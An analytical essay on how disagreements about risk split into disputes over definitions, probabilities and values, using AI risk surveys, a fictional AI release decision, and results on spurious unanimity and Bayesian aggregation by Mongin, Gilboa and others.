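Three people who agree completely about what may happen can still give different probabilities of "catastrophe" because they define the word differently. One who uses it only for extinction will say 1 per cent, one who includes permanent loss of control will say 4 per cent, and one who includes collapse will say 10 per cent. They do not need a rule for unknown probabilities, since they disagree only about what the word covers.

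Stating which event is meant usually ends this sort of dispute, unless something depends on how the word is defined. If a law required action whenever the risk of "catastrophe" exceeded 2 per cent, the parties would have good reason to argue over the definition. They would then be arguing about which losses justify action, which is a question of values.

Writers who know a term is ambiguous can still confuse its meanings. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. Yet it says AI Impacts' 2023 survey found an average "extinction risk" of 14.4 per cent within 100 years, although the survey's question also covered disempowerment.

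A detailed scale can prevent such slips. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, describes each level of severity in terms of physical harm, damaged infrastructure, financial loss and intangible harms, such as effects on rights and democracy, so respondents have the same levels in mind. But putting deaths and lost rights on the same level requires a judgement about how they compare, and some respondents may not share it.

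People can interpret even a shared definition differently. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers. The pollsters defined artificial general intelligence as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22 per cent of the researchers said it already existed, and another 24 per cent expected it within two years. Much of the disagreement is probably over what counts as a "wide range", though some researchers may also know more about the latest systems than others.

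### When the wording changes but the event does not

Different definitions do not explain all the variation in survey answers. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), the institute found in 2023 that the answer format alone could change an estimate about 750,000-fold. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when the institute asked for a percentage. It was roughly 1 in 15 million when the institute asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples, such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

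Extinction meant the same thing in both formats, and nobody's values had changed. The obvious explanation is that the respondents had no settled probability to report. The case is therefore closer to ambiguity about probabilities than to a dispute over meaning, though it may also show that people handle very small numbers badly. Either way, it would be a mistake to treat the two medians as rival expert opinions.

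Questions about timing provide a less extreme example. In AI Impacts' newest survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and an even chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098. Occupations seem to consist of tasks, so it is hard to see why automating them all should take another 56 years. Portfolio reports that the survey team does not know why the gap is so large, although definitions and framing may contribute. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers to both questions from the 2023 survey, where the medians were 2047 and 2110, into a single median of 2073. That is sensible if respondents understood both questions as being about roughly the same event, but otherwise 2073 is not a forecast of either event.

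AI Impacts checks for such effects by randomly giving respondents different versions of a question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the 2023 versions about extinction or disempowerment had medians of 5 or 10 per cent, so small changes in wording did not matter much. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes the survey's finding that between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents gave extinction or severe disempowerment more than a 10 per cent chance. Yet only 38 per cent gave at least that chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, a vaguer category with extinction as the example. Perhaps some respondents do not think disempowerment is extremely bad, which would be a difference in values. Or perhaps the format of the question affected their numbers, as it did in the extinction example.

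Researchers can rarely isolate the effect of wording when other things also change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event about AI risk, which adapted a question from AI Impacts. The median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent range, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers in 2023. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank space, but the respondents had also chosen to attend the event and were answering more than two years after the earlier survey.

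Better wording would not satisfy some critics of these surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts framed the extinction question, and reports the complaint that speculative scenarios distract people from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Someone could accept the 5 per cent figure and still make that complaint. In another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. Portfolio points out that this does not contradict AI Impacts' results, because a person can think an extreme risk is far from negligible and still worry more about other things.

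### Value judgements inside the evidence

The tests assume that people can agree on a number before they argue about values, but philosophers of science have long doubted that the two stages are so separate. One reason is inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, people rightly demand more evidence that a drug is not poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

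Suppose two scientists both think there is a 5 per cent chance that a chemical damages the liver. One thinks that missing a real danger is 9 times as bad as raising a false alarm, and the other thinks it is 99 times as bad. If a false alarm costs 1 and a missed danger costs m, a scientist should call the chemical unsafe when:

p × m > (1 − p) × 1, or p > 1 / (1 + m)

This gives thresholds of 10 per cent and 1 per cent, so one scientist reports that the chemical is safe and the other that it is unsafe. A minister who reads only the reports will think the scientists disagree about the facts.

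The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report the probability of a hypothesis and let others decide what to do, rather than accept or reject it themselves. This solves the minister's problem, because both scientists would report 5 per cent. But scientists also make judgements when they estimate a probability. Heather Douglas, a philosopher who revived the subject in 2000, discussed experiments in which rats received dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers and disagreed about which showed tumours. If 5 slides in 100 show clear tumours and 10 are borderline, the rate is 5 per cent without the borderline slides and 15 per cent with them. Including them risks a false alarm, and leaving them out risks missing a danger.

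Johansen and Rausand find value judgements of this kind throughout engineering risk assessment. Analysts decide which worst case is credible, whether to average harm over a population, how much to discount future harm and how to value injuries in money. Users of an assessment may therefore accept its figure without noticing these judgements, and testing whether people agree on one number will not reveal them. Asking for the figure under each reasonable way of counting is safer. The minister would then learn that the rate is 5 per cent without the borderline slides and 15 per cent with them. The assessment would still depend on values, but she could see where they affect it.

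Inductive risk still leaves a distinction between facts and values. Once the scientists have agreed how to classify borderline slides, they can still be wrong about how many rats have tumours, and a larger experiment can correct them.

### "Deep uncertainty"

The term "deep uncertainty" covers both kinds of ambiguity by definition. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, analysts at RAND, gave the standard definition in 2003. Deep uncertainty exists when analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

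- the right model of how the system works;
- the probabilities of its key variables;
- how desirable the possible outcomes are.

People can disagree about what will happen (the models and probabilities) or about values (how desirable the outcomes are). The phrase "do not know, or cannot agree" also covers both one analyst who is unsure and a group that is divided.

The broad definition suits these analysts' method. They run a computer model under thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for a plan that does reasonably well in most of them. They can vary the weight on wildlife as easily as the probability of a drought. The term "deeply uncertain" covers both, but the difference matters when they find a combination in which the plan fails, because it determines which inquiry should follow. If the plan fails only when droughts are very frequent, hydrologists can investigate how likely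 that is. If it fails only for people who care a great deal about wildlife, the question is how much those people's views should count.

### When only choices are visible

Savage hoped to infer people's probabilities from their choices, but the same choices can fit different combinations of probabilities and values. Suppose a woman is indifferent between a ticket that pays $99 if a catastrophe occurs and one that pays $1 if it does not.

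| What she might think | Value of the catastrophe ticket | Value of the other ticket |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe has a 1% chance, and money is equally useful either way | 0.01 × 99 = 0.99 | 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 |
| A catastrophe has a 10% chance, and money is one eleventh as useful afterwards | 0.10 × 99 ÷ 11 = 0.90 | 0.90 × 1 = 0.90 |

Both accounts explain her indifference, and more bets on the same event will not tell them apart if money is always one eleventh as useful after a catastrophe. In 1971 the economist Robert Aumann put a similar problem to Savage. A man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation may prefer to bet on her survival because he would not enjoy the winnings if she died, even if he thinks she is no more likely to live than to die. Savage's theory still assigns him a unique probability, but only by assuming a prize is worth the same in every state.

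Governments present the same difficulty. An agency that spends heavily to prevent an accident may think it has a 1 per cent chance of happening and would cause a loss of 1,000, or a 10 per cent chance and a loss of 100. The expected loss is 10 in both cases, so we cannot tell from votes and budgets alone whether two parties differ in their probabilities or their values. Somebody has to ask them, and those questions have the same wording problems as the surveys.

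### Two AI papers

*Dark Speculation* and *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* both argue that conventional risk analysis is inadequate for AI, but they give different reasons.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, say that "deep ambiguity" makes catastrophic harm from AI hard to estimate. They mean that nobody has yet imagined many of the relevant events, which they say goes beyond Knightian uncertainty. In this report's terms, it is ignorance. The test about true probabilities does not apply, because nobody can ask for the probability of an event they have not thought of.

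To show what is missing, Carpenter and colleagues borrow a standard insurance model, in which the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + ... + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of events up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If insurers expect one event every 50 years on average, with an average loss of 10 billion dollars, the expected loss is 200 million dollars a year. An event that nobody has imagined adds nothing to this estimate, however bad it would be. The proposed remedy is for one team to write detailed scenarios of catastrophe and a separate team of insurance underwriters to estimate their probabilities and costs. Repeating this process moves events from "unimagined" to "imagined", so that people can begin to dispute their probabilities in the ordinary way.

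Their model for this is an American terrorism insurance exercise. Insurers imagine a car bomb in Atlanta containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, with the street corner and wind direction specified. They then estimate property damage, interrupted business and workers' compensation claims. The exercise works because insurance contracts already define those losses. AI harms may lack such definitions. Carpenter and colleagues recognise this when they ask what an "adverse event" from AI would look like and note that medicine took over a century to standardize its vocabulary for the harms of drugs. Part of their problem is therefore interpretative, and underwriters cannot settle it, because the cost of a scenario in which a country's citizens lose political power depends on whose valuation they use.

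Fry (2025) criticizes the approach of the EU's AI Act in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*. Fry argues that some AI technologies present "deep uncertainties" in which neither the probability nor the impact of bad outcomes can be calculated. Fry also argues that the notion of risk is inherently normative, so it reproduces dominant views about whose interests matter and excludes marginalized groups.

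These arguments are independent. If researchers established that a system for sorting job applications wrongly rejects 5 per cent of qualified applicants, that would weaken the claim that its risks are incalculable, but not the complaint that the people who set the acceptable error rate never asked the applicants. Conversely, a regulator could consult every affected group and still have no idea how often a new system will fail. The word "impact" fits both arguments, because an impact can be incalculable when nobody knows its size or when people disagree about how to value it.

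Fry's account of risk-based regulation uses the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin's list of five tasks for a regulator: defining what is at risk and for whom, setting the acceptable level of risk, assessing the risk, putting it in a category, and linking the categories to resources. Unknown probabilities mainly affect the assessment. The complaint about excluded interests mainly concerns what the regulator chooses to protect and what level of risk it accepts. Even in European meat inspection, where inspectors can measure *Salmonella*, somebody first had to decide that the risk in question was to public health.

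### Repairs to the vocabulary

Several writers have tried to improve the terminology. Johansen and Rausand divide ambiguity into three categories, each with its own remedy.

| Category | What it means | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | One can interpret a statement in two or more ways | Specify the wording |
| Contextual | Risk information rests on several legitimate premises, contexts or bodies of knowledge | Clarify the premises and remove mismatches between them |
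| Normative | Values and norms within the assessment conflict | State the value judgements and make them consistent |

The linguistic category is a useful addition, as *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, illustrates. The institute asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a rapid-progress scenario. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute first reported as the probability of that scenario. These quantities are different, because if every panellist were certain that exactly 23 per cent would choose the rapid scenario, nobody would expect it to be the majority's answer. After criticism, the institute restored the wording of the question, which required no new evidence or debate about values.

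The other categories work less well for distinguishing Ellsberg's problem from the governance one. Contextual ambiguity, like Johansen and Rausand's general definition of ambiguity, covers disputes about probabilities as well as disputes about meaning. Their definition of normative ambiguity leaves out whether a risk is tolerable when weighed against other aims, which is the main question about smoking in bars. Ellsberg's urn has no obvious place in the classification either, because the general definition requires several interpretations of the available information, whereas Ellsberg's bettor interprets the information correctly but has too little of it. The classification is a good checklist for writing risk assessments, as it was meant to be, but both standard examples fall at its edge or outside it. It also gives "normative ambiguity" a second technical meaning.

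Horlick-Jones and Rosenhead (2013), in *Ambiguity and therapy in risk management*, define ambiguity more broadly, as the existence of several plausible ways of making sense of a decision. They compare untangling these with therapy. The broader definition suits a facilitator who arrives at an organisation without knowing what its members disagree about, but the facilitator must still find out whether the members need data or a discussion of their aims.

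Another repair is to redefine "risk". Aven and colleagues argue that the Ellsberg paradox supports newer definitions in which uncertainty, rather than probability, is a main component of risk. An analyst who adopts such a definition has to report both the estimate and how weak the evidence for it is, so unknown probabilities no longer need a separate label. But two people can agree on the estimate and on how weak the evidence is, and still disagree about whether the risk is worth taking.

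None of these fixes is likely to displace the old usage, which has had decades to become established in each field. It is easier to say what is ambiguous. "We don't know how often this will happen", "we don't agree that this is harm" and "we don't agree how much of this harm to accept" are longer than "the risk is ambiguous", but an economist and a sociologist will understand each of them in the same way.

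## One AI release decision worked through both kinds

The following case is fictional, and so are its numbers. A developer has finished an AI model and must either release it or delay it. Release is worth +10 if no catastrophe follows and −1000 if one does. Delay is worth 0, which assumes that waiting does no harm. If p is the probability that release leads to a catastrophe, the expected utility of release is:

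EU(release) = 10 × (1 − p) − 1000 × p = 10 − 1010p

Release is better than delay when p is below 10/1010, or about 0.99 per cent.

### Agreed values, unknown probability

Suppose everyone accepts these values, but the model's evaluators can say only that p is between 0.1 and 5 per cent. Release is then worth anything from 8.99 to −40.5. The developer faces ambiguity only about probabilities.

| Approach | Probability used | Value of release | Advice |
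|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | 5% | −40.5 | Delay |
| Weighted rule, α = 2/3 | 3.37% | −24.0 | Delay |
| Expected utility, every p in the range equally likely | 2.55% | −15.8 | Delay |
| Expected utility, every doubling of p equally likely | 1.25% | −2.7 | Delay |
| Expected utility, with 0.71% as the best guess | 0.71% | 2.9 | Release |
| Maximality | Every p in the range | −40.5 to 8.99 | No preference |

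A developer who uses maxmin expected utility, which ranks options by their lowest expected utility, delays the release. But a developer who uses ordinary expected utility also delays if they think every p in the range is equally likely. A developer who uses the weighted rule releases the model only if α is below about 0.18.

The figure of 0.71 per cent is about seven times the bottom of the range and one seventh of the top, so it looks like a natural middle to someone who thinks in multiples. Such a person might think p is as likely to be between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent as between 2 and 4 per cent. Her average is then 1.25 per cent, because the high values raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. If she uses 0.71 per cent instead, she releases a model that, given her own beliefs, she should delay.

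More evidence could settle the matter. If further tests showed that p was at most 0.5 per cent, release would be worth at least 4.95, and every approach in the table would recommend it.

### Agreed probability, disputed values

Now suppose everyone agrees that p is exactly 0.5 per cent, but two parties have different value profiles, meaning they weigh the benefits and harms differently. Party A values a catastrophe at −1000. Party B also considers the generations who would never be born, so it values a catastrophe at −10,000. Both value a safe release at +10.

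Party A: 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1000 = 4.95

Party B: 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 10,000 = −40.05

A wants to release the model and B wants to delay it, so this is a case of normative ambiguity. A would release the model at any probability below 0.99 per cent, but B's limit is about 0.1 per cent.

Interpretative ambiguity could divide people in the same way. Suppose the evaluators find a separate 1 per cent chance that the model will disable a country's hospital computers for a week. Someone who calls that a serious accident and leaves it out of this calculation still uses a p of 0.5 per cent and gets 4.95, while someone who calls it a catastrophe uses 1.5 per cent and gets −5.15, even if both value a catastrophe at −1000.

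### What better evidence does to the dispute

The table shows what happens to A and B if the evaluators start with the original range and then narrow it.

| Range of p | Value of release to A | Value of release to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 5% | −40.5 to 8.99 | −490.5 to −0.01 | A's choice depends on p, B delays |
| 0.2% to 0.8% | 1.92 to 7.98 | −70.08 to −10.02 | A releases, B delays |
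| 2% to 5% | −40.5 to −10.2 | −490.5 to −190.2 | Both delay |

If the evaluators narrow the range to between 0.2 and 0.8 per cent, release is better for A and worse for B at every probability in the range. Both are now certain which option is better, but they still disagree. The evidence may even have started the argument, because if A follows maxmin expected utility, both would have chosen delay under the original range and nobody would have noticed that their values differed.

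If the range turns out to be 2 to 5 per cent, both parties choose delay, even though B still considers a catastrophe ten times as bad as A does. They agree on what to do now but not on when the delay should end. If engineers then add a safeguard that reduces p from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the parties will return to their earlier dispute, in which A wants to release the model and B does not.

### An objection that fits no number

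Party C objects that the people exposed to the risk never consented to it. C would raise this objection at any p above zero, whether 0.2, 0.5 or 2 per cent, and even if B adopted A's values. If p were zero, nobody would be exposed and the objection would lapse.

Subtracting a penalty for the lack of consent would not capture C's objection. A penalty of 5 would lower release's value to A from 4.95 to −0.05, just enough to make delay better. But if the benefit of a safe release then rose from 10 to 11, release would be better again, and C does not think that making the model slightly more useful excuses the developer from asking. An infinite penalty would make any option with the slightest chance of exposing one person without consent infinitely bad, so a developer who asked nobody would score the same as one who lost a single consent form.

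C's objection makes more sense as a condition an option must meet before anyone compares expected utilities. The condition still needs defending, because a strict version would rule out most new technologies: a catastrophe could affect everybody, and nobody can obtain everybody's consent. C might accept approval by an elected body instead, but would then have to explain why a majority can consent for the rest. A and B could bargain over a number between 1,000 and 10,000, whereas C disagrees with both about what the decision should depend on.

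### A testing mandate that both sides want

In the cases so far, the parties disagreed about either probabilities or values. When they disagree about both, the two disagreements can cancel out.

Suppose a government proposes mandatory safety tests for new AI models. Party 1 wants AI development to slow down, so the mandate is worth +1 to it if development slows and −1 if it does not. The values are reversed for party 2. Having no mandate is worth 0 to both. Party 1 thinks the tests will take months and puts the probability of a slowdown at 0.8. Party 2 thinks a single official test will replace many private ones and puts the probability at 0.2.

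Party 1: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

Party 2: 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6

Both parties support the mandate and expect the same gain from it. But the probability of a slowdown can't be both 0.8 and 0.2, so at least one party is wrong, and one of them will end up with −1 whatever happens. They would support the mandate even if it lowered each party's payoff by 0.1. Each would then expect to gain 0.5, although their actual payoffs would add up to −0.2 whether or not development slowed.

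Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity, meaning that people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) gives the example of a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its rich neighbour. Everyone in the poor country wants the bridge. Some want the old way of life to disappear, and expect foreign goods and customs to flood in. Others want to preserve that way of life, and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience.

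Mongin criticizes the Pareto principle, a basic assumption of welfare economics that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. He argues that a preference alone gives no one else a reason to adopt it. An official acting for both parties has to look at their reasons, which contradict each other in the case of the mandate. The mandate may still be a good idea, but the parties' agreement is no evidence that it is.

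He also distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic authority. If both parties vote for the mandate, their votes may entitle the government to introduce it. But that wouldn't mean they agree about whether AI development should slow down. Support is also likely to collapse once the effects are visible, because one of the parties will then want to repeal the mandate.

Spurious unanimity can also arise from a smaller difference between probabilities. Suppose party 1 gives a slowdown a probability of 0.8 and party 2 gives it 0.7, so party 2 now opposes the mandate. Consider the combined event that the mandate slows development and an ordinary die shows 4 or less. Party 1 gives this event a probability of 0.8 × 2/3, or 0.53, and party 2 gives it 0.7 × 2/3, or 0.47. Both would support a policy that gave party 1 its preferred outcome if the event happened and party 2 its preferred outcome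 if it did not. Mongin shows that in Savage's theory, one can construct such a case whenever two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders. Real cases are probably less common than this suggests, because governments rarely make policy depend on random devices such as dice.

People can also be spuriously unanimous about procedures. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes supporters and opponents of an amendment who each believe that more than two thirds of voters are on their side, so both groups support a two-thirds majority rule.

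The agreement between A and B when p was 2 to 5 per cent is different, because neither one's support for delay depends on the other being mistaken. They accept the same probabilities, and both rank a safe release above delay and delay above catastrophe. They disagree only about how bad a catastrophe would be.

### Mongin's impossibility result

Spurious unanimity causes a serious problem for anyone trying to combine the views of several people. Imagine a regulator who wants to act on behalf of parties 1 and 2. Two requirements seem reasonable:

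1. The regulator's choices obey Savage's postulates, so the regulator maximizes expected utility with one probability assignment and one set of values.
2. The regulator follows the Pareto principle.

In 1979 the economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed that requirements like these conflict when people differ in both beliefs and values. Mongin proved the result within Savage's own theory in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation* (1995), and gives a simple version for two people, using a related theory, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*. If the two people's probabilities differ, and their values differ in more than scale or sign, a regulator can meet both requirements only by copying one person's probabilities and values and ignoring the other person. A stricter Pareto principle also requires the regulator to side with one person whenever the other is indifferent. Even copying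 one person then fails, so no solution exists.

Two tickets show why. The first pays party 1 a dollar if AI development slows and doesn't affect party 2. If party 1 values money in proportion to its amount, it will want the ticket at any price below 80 cents and refuse it at any higher price. Since party 2 is indifferent, a regulator who gives party 1 any weight must agree with party 1 at every price, and so must use a probability of 0.8. The second ticket pays party 2 a dollar if development slows and doesn't affect party 1. By the same reasoning, a regulator who gives party 2 any weight must use 0.2. The regulator can use only one probability for a slowdown, so it must give one of the parties no weight.

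The argument requires options that matter to only one party. The mandate doesn't qualify, because each party gains exactly what the other loses. This is a small limitation in practice, since most people care about some things that don't affect anyone else.

Mongin looked for a way to keep both requirements. The contradiction disappears if an outcome's value can depend on the state of the world, but then people's choices no longer reveal definite probabilities for the regulator to combine. When Mongin added assumptions to recover the probabilities, versions of the impossibility returned.

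### Ranges instead of single figures

Ranges of probabilities may be easier to combine than exact ones, since two ranges can overlap. Suppose that, as under maximality, each party prefers one option to another only if the first is better at every probability in that party's range. According to Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Eric Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that a regulator can then follow the Pareto principle and give everyone some weight if at least one probability assignment is in everyone's set of priors.

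For example, if party 1 puts the probability of a slowdown at 0.4 to 0.9 and party 2 puts it at 0.1 to 0.6, the regulator can use any range within 0.4 to 0.6. The spurious unanimity also disappears, because the mandate is worth −0.2 to party 1 at 0.4 and −0.2 to party 2 at 0.6, so neither is sure enough to support it. If their ranges were 0.7 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.3, both would still support the mandate, and the regulator would have to ignore one of them.

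This solution is fragile. Nakamura considers people who think some probabilities in their range are more plausible than others. The regulator can then give everyone weight only if there is at least one probability assignment that they all consider most plausible. Even if their ranges are nearly identical, the impossibility returns if they disagree slightly about which assignment is most plausible.

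People can be spuriously unanimous even when their probability ranges are identical. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) imagine two politicians, Ann and Bob, who compare a reform with the status quo. Both think the first of two possible states has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and both value the status quo at 0.

| | Reform in the first state | Reform in the second state | Expected utility of the reform |
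|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30 | −70 | −50 to 10 |
| Bob | −70 | 30 | −50 to 10 |

Neither Ann nor Bob will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because Ann thinks the reform could be better if the first state is likely, and Bob thinks it could be better if that state is unlikely. But the reform has a combined value of −40 in both states, so society has reason to say it even though neither of them will. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a regulator who always respects shared doubts of this kind has to adopt one person's values, except where everyone with any weight holds the same single probability assignment. They recommend respecting such doubts only where people have the same tastes. So the members of a committee may all refuse to endorse the current rules without agreeing that the rules should change.

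### Averaging beliefs and values separately

The best-known reply to the impossibility result restricts the Pareto principle. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing (and dying) at −5, and no duel at 0, so each will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is more than five sixths. Their beliefs can't both be right, yet the ordinary Pareto principle implies that society should favour the duel because both men do.

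Gilboa and colleagues apply the principle only to options whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be indifferent too. The parties disagree about the probability of a slowdown, so the principle no longer applies to the tickets, and the regulator doesn't have to follow either party.

They prove that society satisfies the restricted principle exactly when its probabilities are a weighted combination of individual probabilities and its values are a weighted combination of individual values. With equal weights, the regulator in the mandate case gives a slowdown a probability of 0.5. The parties' values cancel out, so the mandate is worth nothing to the regulator. If it also imposes a loss of 0.1 on each party, the regulator rejects it even though both parties want it.

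Gilboa and colleagues also had a political reason for wanting this result. If combining everyone's preferences were impossible, a government elected by a narrow majority might feel excused from representing anyone but its own voters. Their theorem removes that excuse, but additional conditions are needed to stop a government from giving some people a weight of zero.

It also does not determine the weights, which matter a great deal to A and B. They agree that p is 0.5 per cent, so only their values need combining. If B's weight is w and A's is 1 − w, the value of release is:

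(1 − w) × 4.95 + w × (−40.05) = 4.95 − 45w

The regulator should delay if w is above 0.11. Equal weights give −17.55, a clear case for delay. But one might object that B gets its way simply by using bigger numbers. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation*, mention a different approach, relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's values to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. A's values run from −1000 to 10 and B's from −10,000 to 10, so the regulator divides A's result by 1010 and B's by 10,010:

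4.95 / 1010 − 40.05 / 10,010 = 0.0049 − 0.0040 = 0.0009

After rescaling, the regulator should release the model, by a tiny margin, even though neither party has changed its mind. If B really believes that a catastrophe is ten times as bad as A thinks, rescaling discards most of that belief. Without rescaling, though, any party could increase its influence by exaggerating, so the choice of whether to rescale is also a dispute about fairness.

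### Looking for a shared probability

Averaging can also overrule a unanimous preference that looks much less like a bet. Suppose A thinks the probability of a catastrophe is 0.8 per cent and B thinks it is 0.05 per cent. Release is worth 1.92 to A, who is not very worried about the size of the loss, and about 5 to B, who thinks the loss is very unlikely. Both want to release. But with the average probability of 0.425 per cent and the average loss of 5500, release is worth about −13.4. Howard Raiffa noticed this possibility for a panel of experts in 1968, and thought the averages were the better guide.

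*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, a later article by Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), proposes a different test, which is whether there is any single probability assignment at which everyone would still favour the option. If there is, the parties may be sharing a real benefit; otherwise they are in effect betting against each other. The mandate fails this test because party 1 wants it only if the probability of a slowdown is above 0.5, and party 2 wants it only if that probability is below 0.5.

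In their example of a deal that passes, a start-up will make 10 million dollars if it succeeds and lose the initial 1 million if it fails. The founder puts the chance of success at 0.9. An investor puts it at 0.3, but is still willing to provide the million dollars in return for half the profit. They disagree about the odds, but both would accept the deal at either figure.

The table applies several tests to the mandate and the release decision. Gilboa and colleagues credit Gabi Gayer with the test that uses everyone's probabilities.

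| Test | Testing mandate | Release, with A at 0.8% and B at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Does each party favour it at its own probability? | Yes | Yes |
| Would both favour it at some shared probability? | No | Yes, at any p below about 0.1% |
| Would each also favour it at the other's probability? | No | No, B would delay at 0.8% |
| Do equally weighted averages favour it? | No, its value is 0 | No, its value is about −13.4 |

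Gilboa and colleagues made the test of a shared probability lenient because they wanted to overrule as few unanimous preferences as possible. Regulators who know people's values can apply it without knowing their beliefs. The shared probability need not be close to anyone's actual estimate, since everybody could be wrong. This seems too lenient for the release decision. B supports release only because it thinks a catastrophe very unlikely, while A thinks it sixteen times as likely. At A's figure, release would be worth −70.08 to B. Anyone relying on B's support should at least make sure B has heard why A's estimate is so much higher.

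Mongin also argues that unanimity can be spurious even without uncertainty. In another version of the bridge story, everyone knows that the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and make the poor better off. One group wants only the destruction and the other only the improvement, but each accepts the other effect to get the one it wants. Economists usually consider such agreements unobjectionable, because tastes, unlike beliefs, can't be mistaken. They seem to be right that this case differs from the mandate, because both groups will get what they expected, whereas the mandate is certain to disappoint one of its supporters.

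### When everyone agrees on the probability

Even when people agree on a probability, it can be a poor guide. Mongin describes two people who each draw a ball from an urn of mostly black balls and a few white ones, replacing it afterwards. Neither sees the other's ball. Each is asked how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them, meaning none or two. Someone who drew a white ball will think this unlikely, because the other person probably drew a black one. If both say it is unlikely, an observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the total is certainly even.

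The same thing could happen with the AI model. Suppose it will cause a catastrophe only if it has two separate flaws, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of being present. Two testers each check for one of them. Each finds her flaw and reports a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe, which is the chance that the other flaw is also present. Every weighted average of the two reports is also 0.5 per cent, and at that figure party A would release the model. But a tester who had found nothing would have reported zero, so the two reports together mean that both flaws are present and a catastrophe is certain.

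*Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) calls this problem complementary ignorance and notes that a geometric average of people's probabilities can avoid it. To take this average, one multiplies the testers' probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Each tester gives zero probability to the absence of the flaw she found. Any possibility in which either flaw is missing therefore gets zero, so the possibility that both are present gets a probability of 1.

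Pivato and Tchouante argue that someone who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the restricted Pareto principle already knows enough to pool their private information. That is true of the two testers, whose beliefs reveal which flaws they have found. The regulator could also avoid the problem by asking the testers what they found as well as how likely they think a catastrophe is. Pooling information would not necessarily help parties 1 and 2, who may have read the same studies of the mandate and still disagree about whether it will slow development.

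## What each kind of ambiguity implies for precaution

Unknown probabilities justify caution only when combined with other assumptions, several of which are about values. In the release example, delay was the cautious choice because it carried no danger of its own and because a catastrophe was a hundred times as bad as a safe release was good.

### From unknown probabilities to precaution

The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin, the rule that ranks options by their worst outcome, but only for special circumstances. In 2006 Stephen Gardiner, also a philosopher, built a version of the precautionary principle on Rawls's conditions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks whether regulators should follow it, and uses AI as one of his examples. The argument runs as follows:

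1. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
2. The person choosing cares little about any gains beyond what the safest option guarantees.
3. The other options have possible outcomes that she could hardly accept.
4. These outcomes are realistic.
5. When all this is true, she should choose the option with the best worst outcome.
6. She should therefore take precautions.

Only the first premise is about missing probabilities; the second and third are value judgements. The fourth, which Gardiner added, requires at least a rough probability, because a regulator who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has judged it very unlikely.

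For AI, the second premise is the hardest to defend. A patient waiting for a drug that AI might help to discover cares a great deal about the gains. Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst-case scenarios for AI would also eliminate extraordinary benefits to health, safety and wealth. He makes the same objection to Gardiner's claim that climate change satisfies the conditions, because following maximin on climate would probably make energy much more expensive and increase poverty.

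If the second premise is true, the argument risks being trivial, because nobody needs a theory to justify paying a dollar to remove a possible catastrophe. If the premise is false, maximin can be far too expensive for the loss it prevents. Sunstein imagines a technology that might bring net benefits of 2 billion dollars a year or net losses of 10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it. He also imagines a society facing many potential catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious hazards with known probabilities of up to 90 per cent. If the society follows maximin, it may spend everything on the potential catastrophes and have nothing left for harms that are almost certain.

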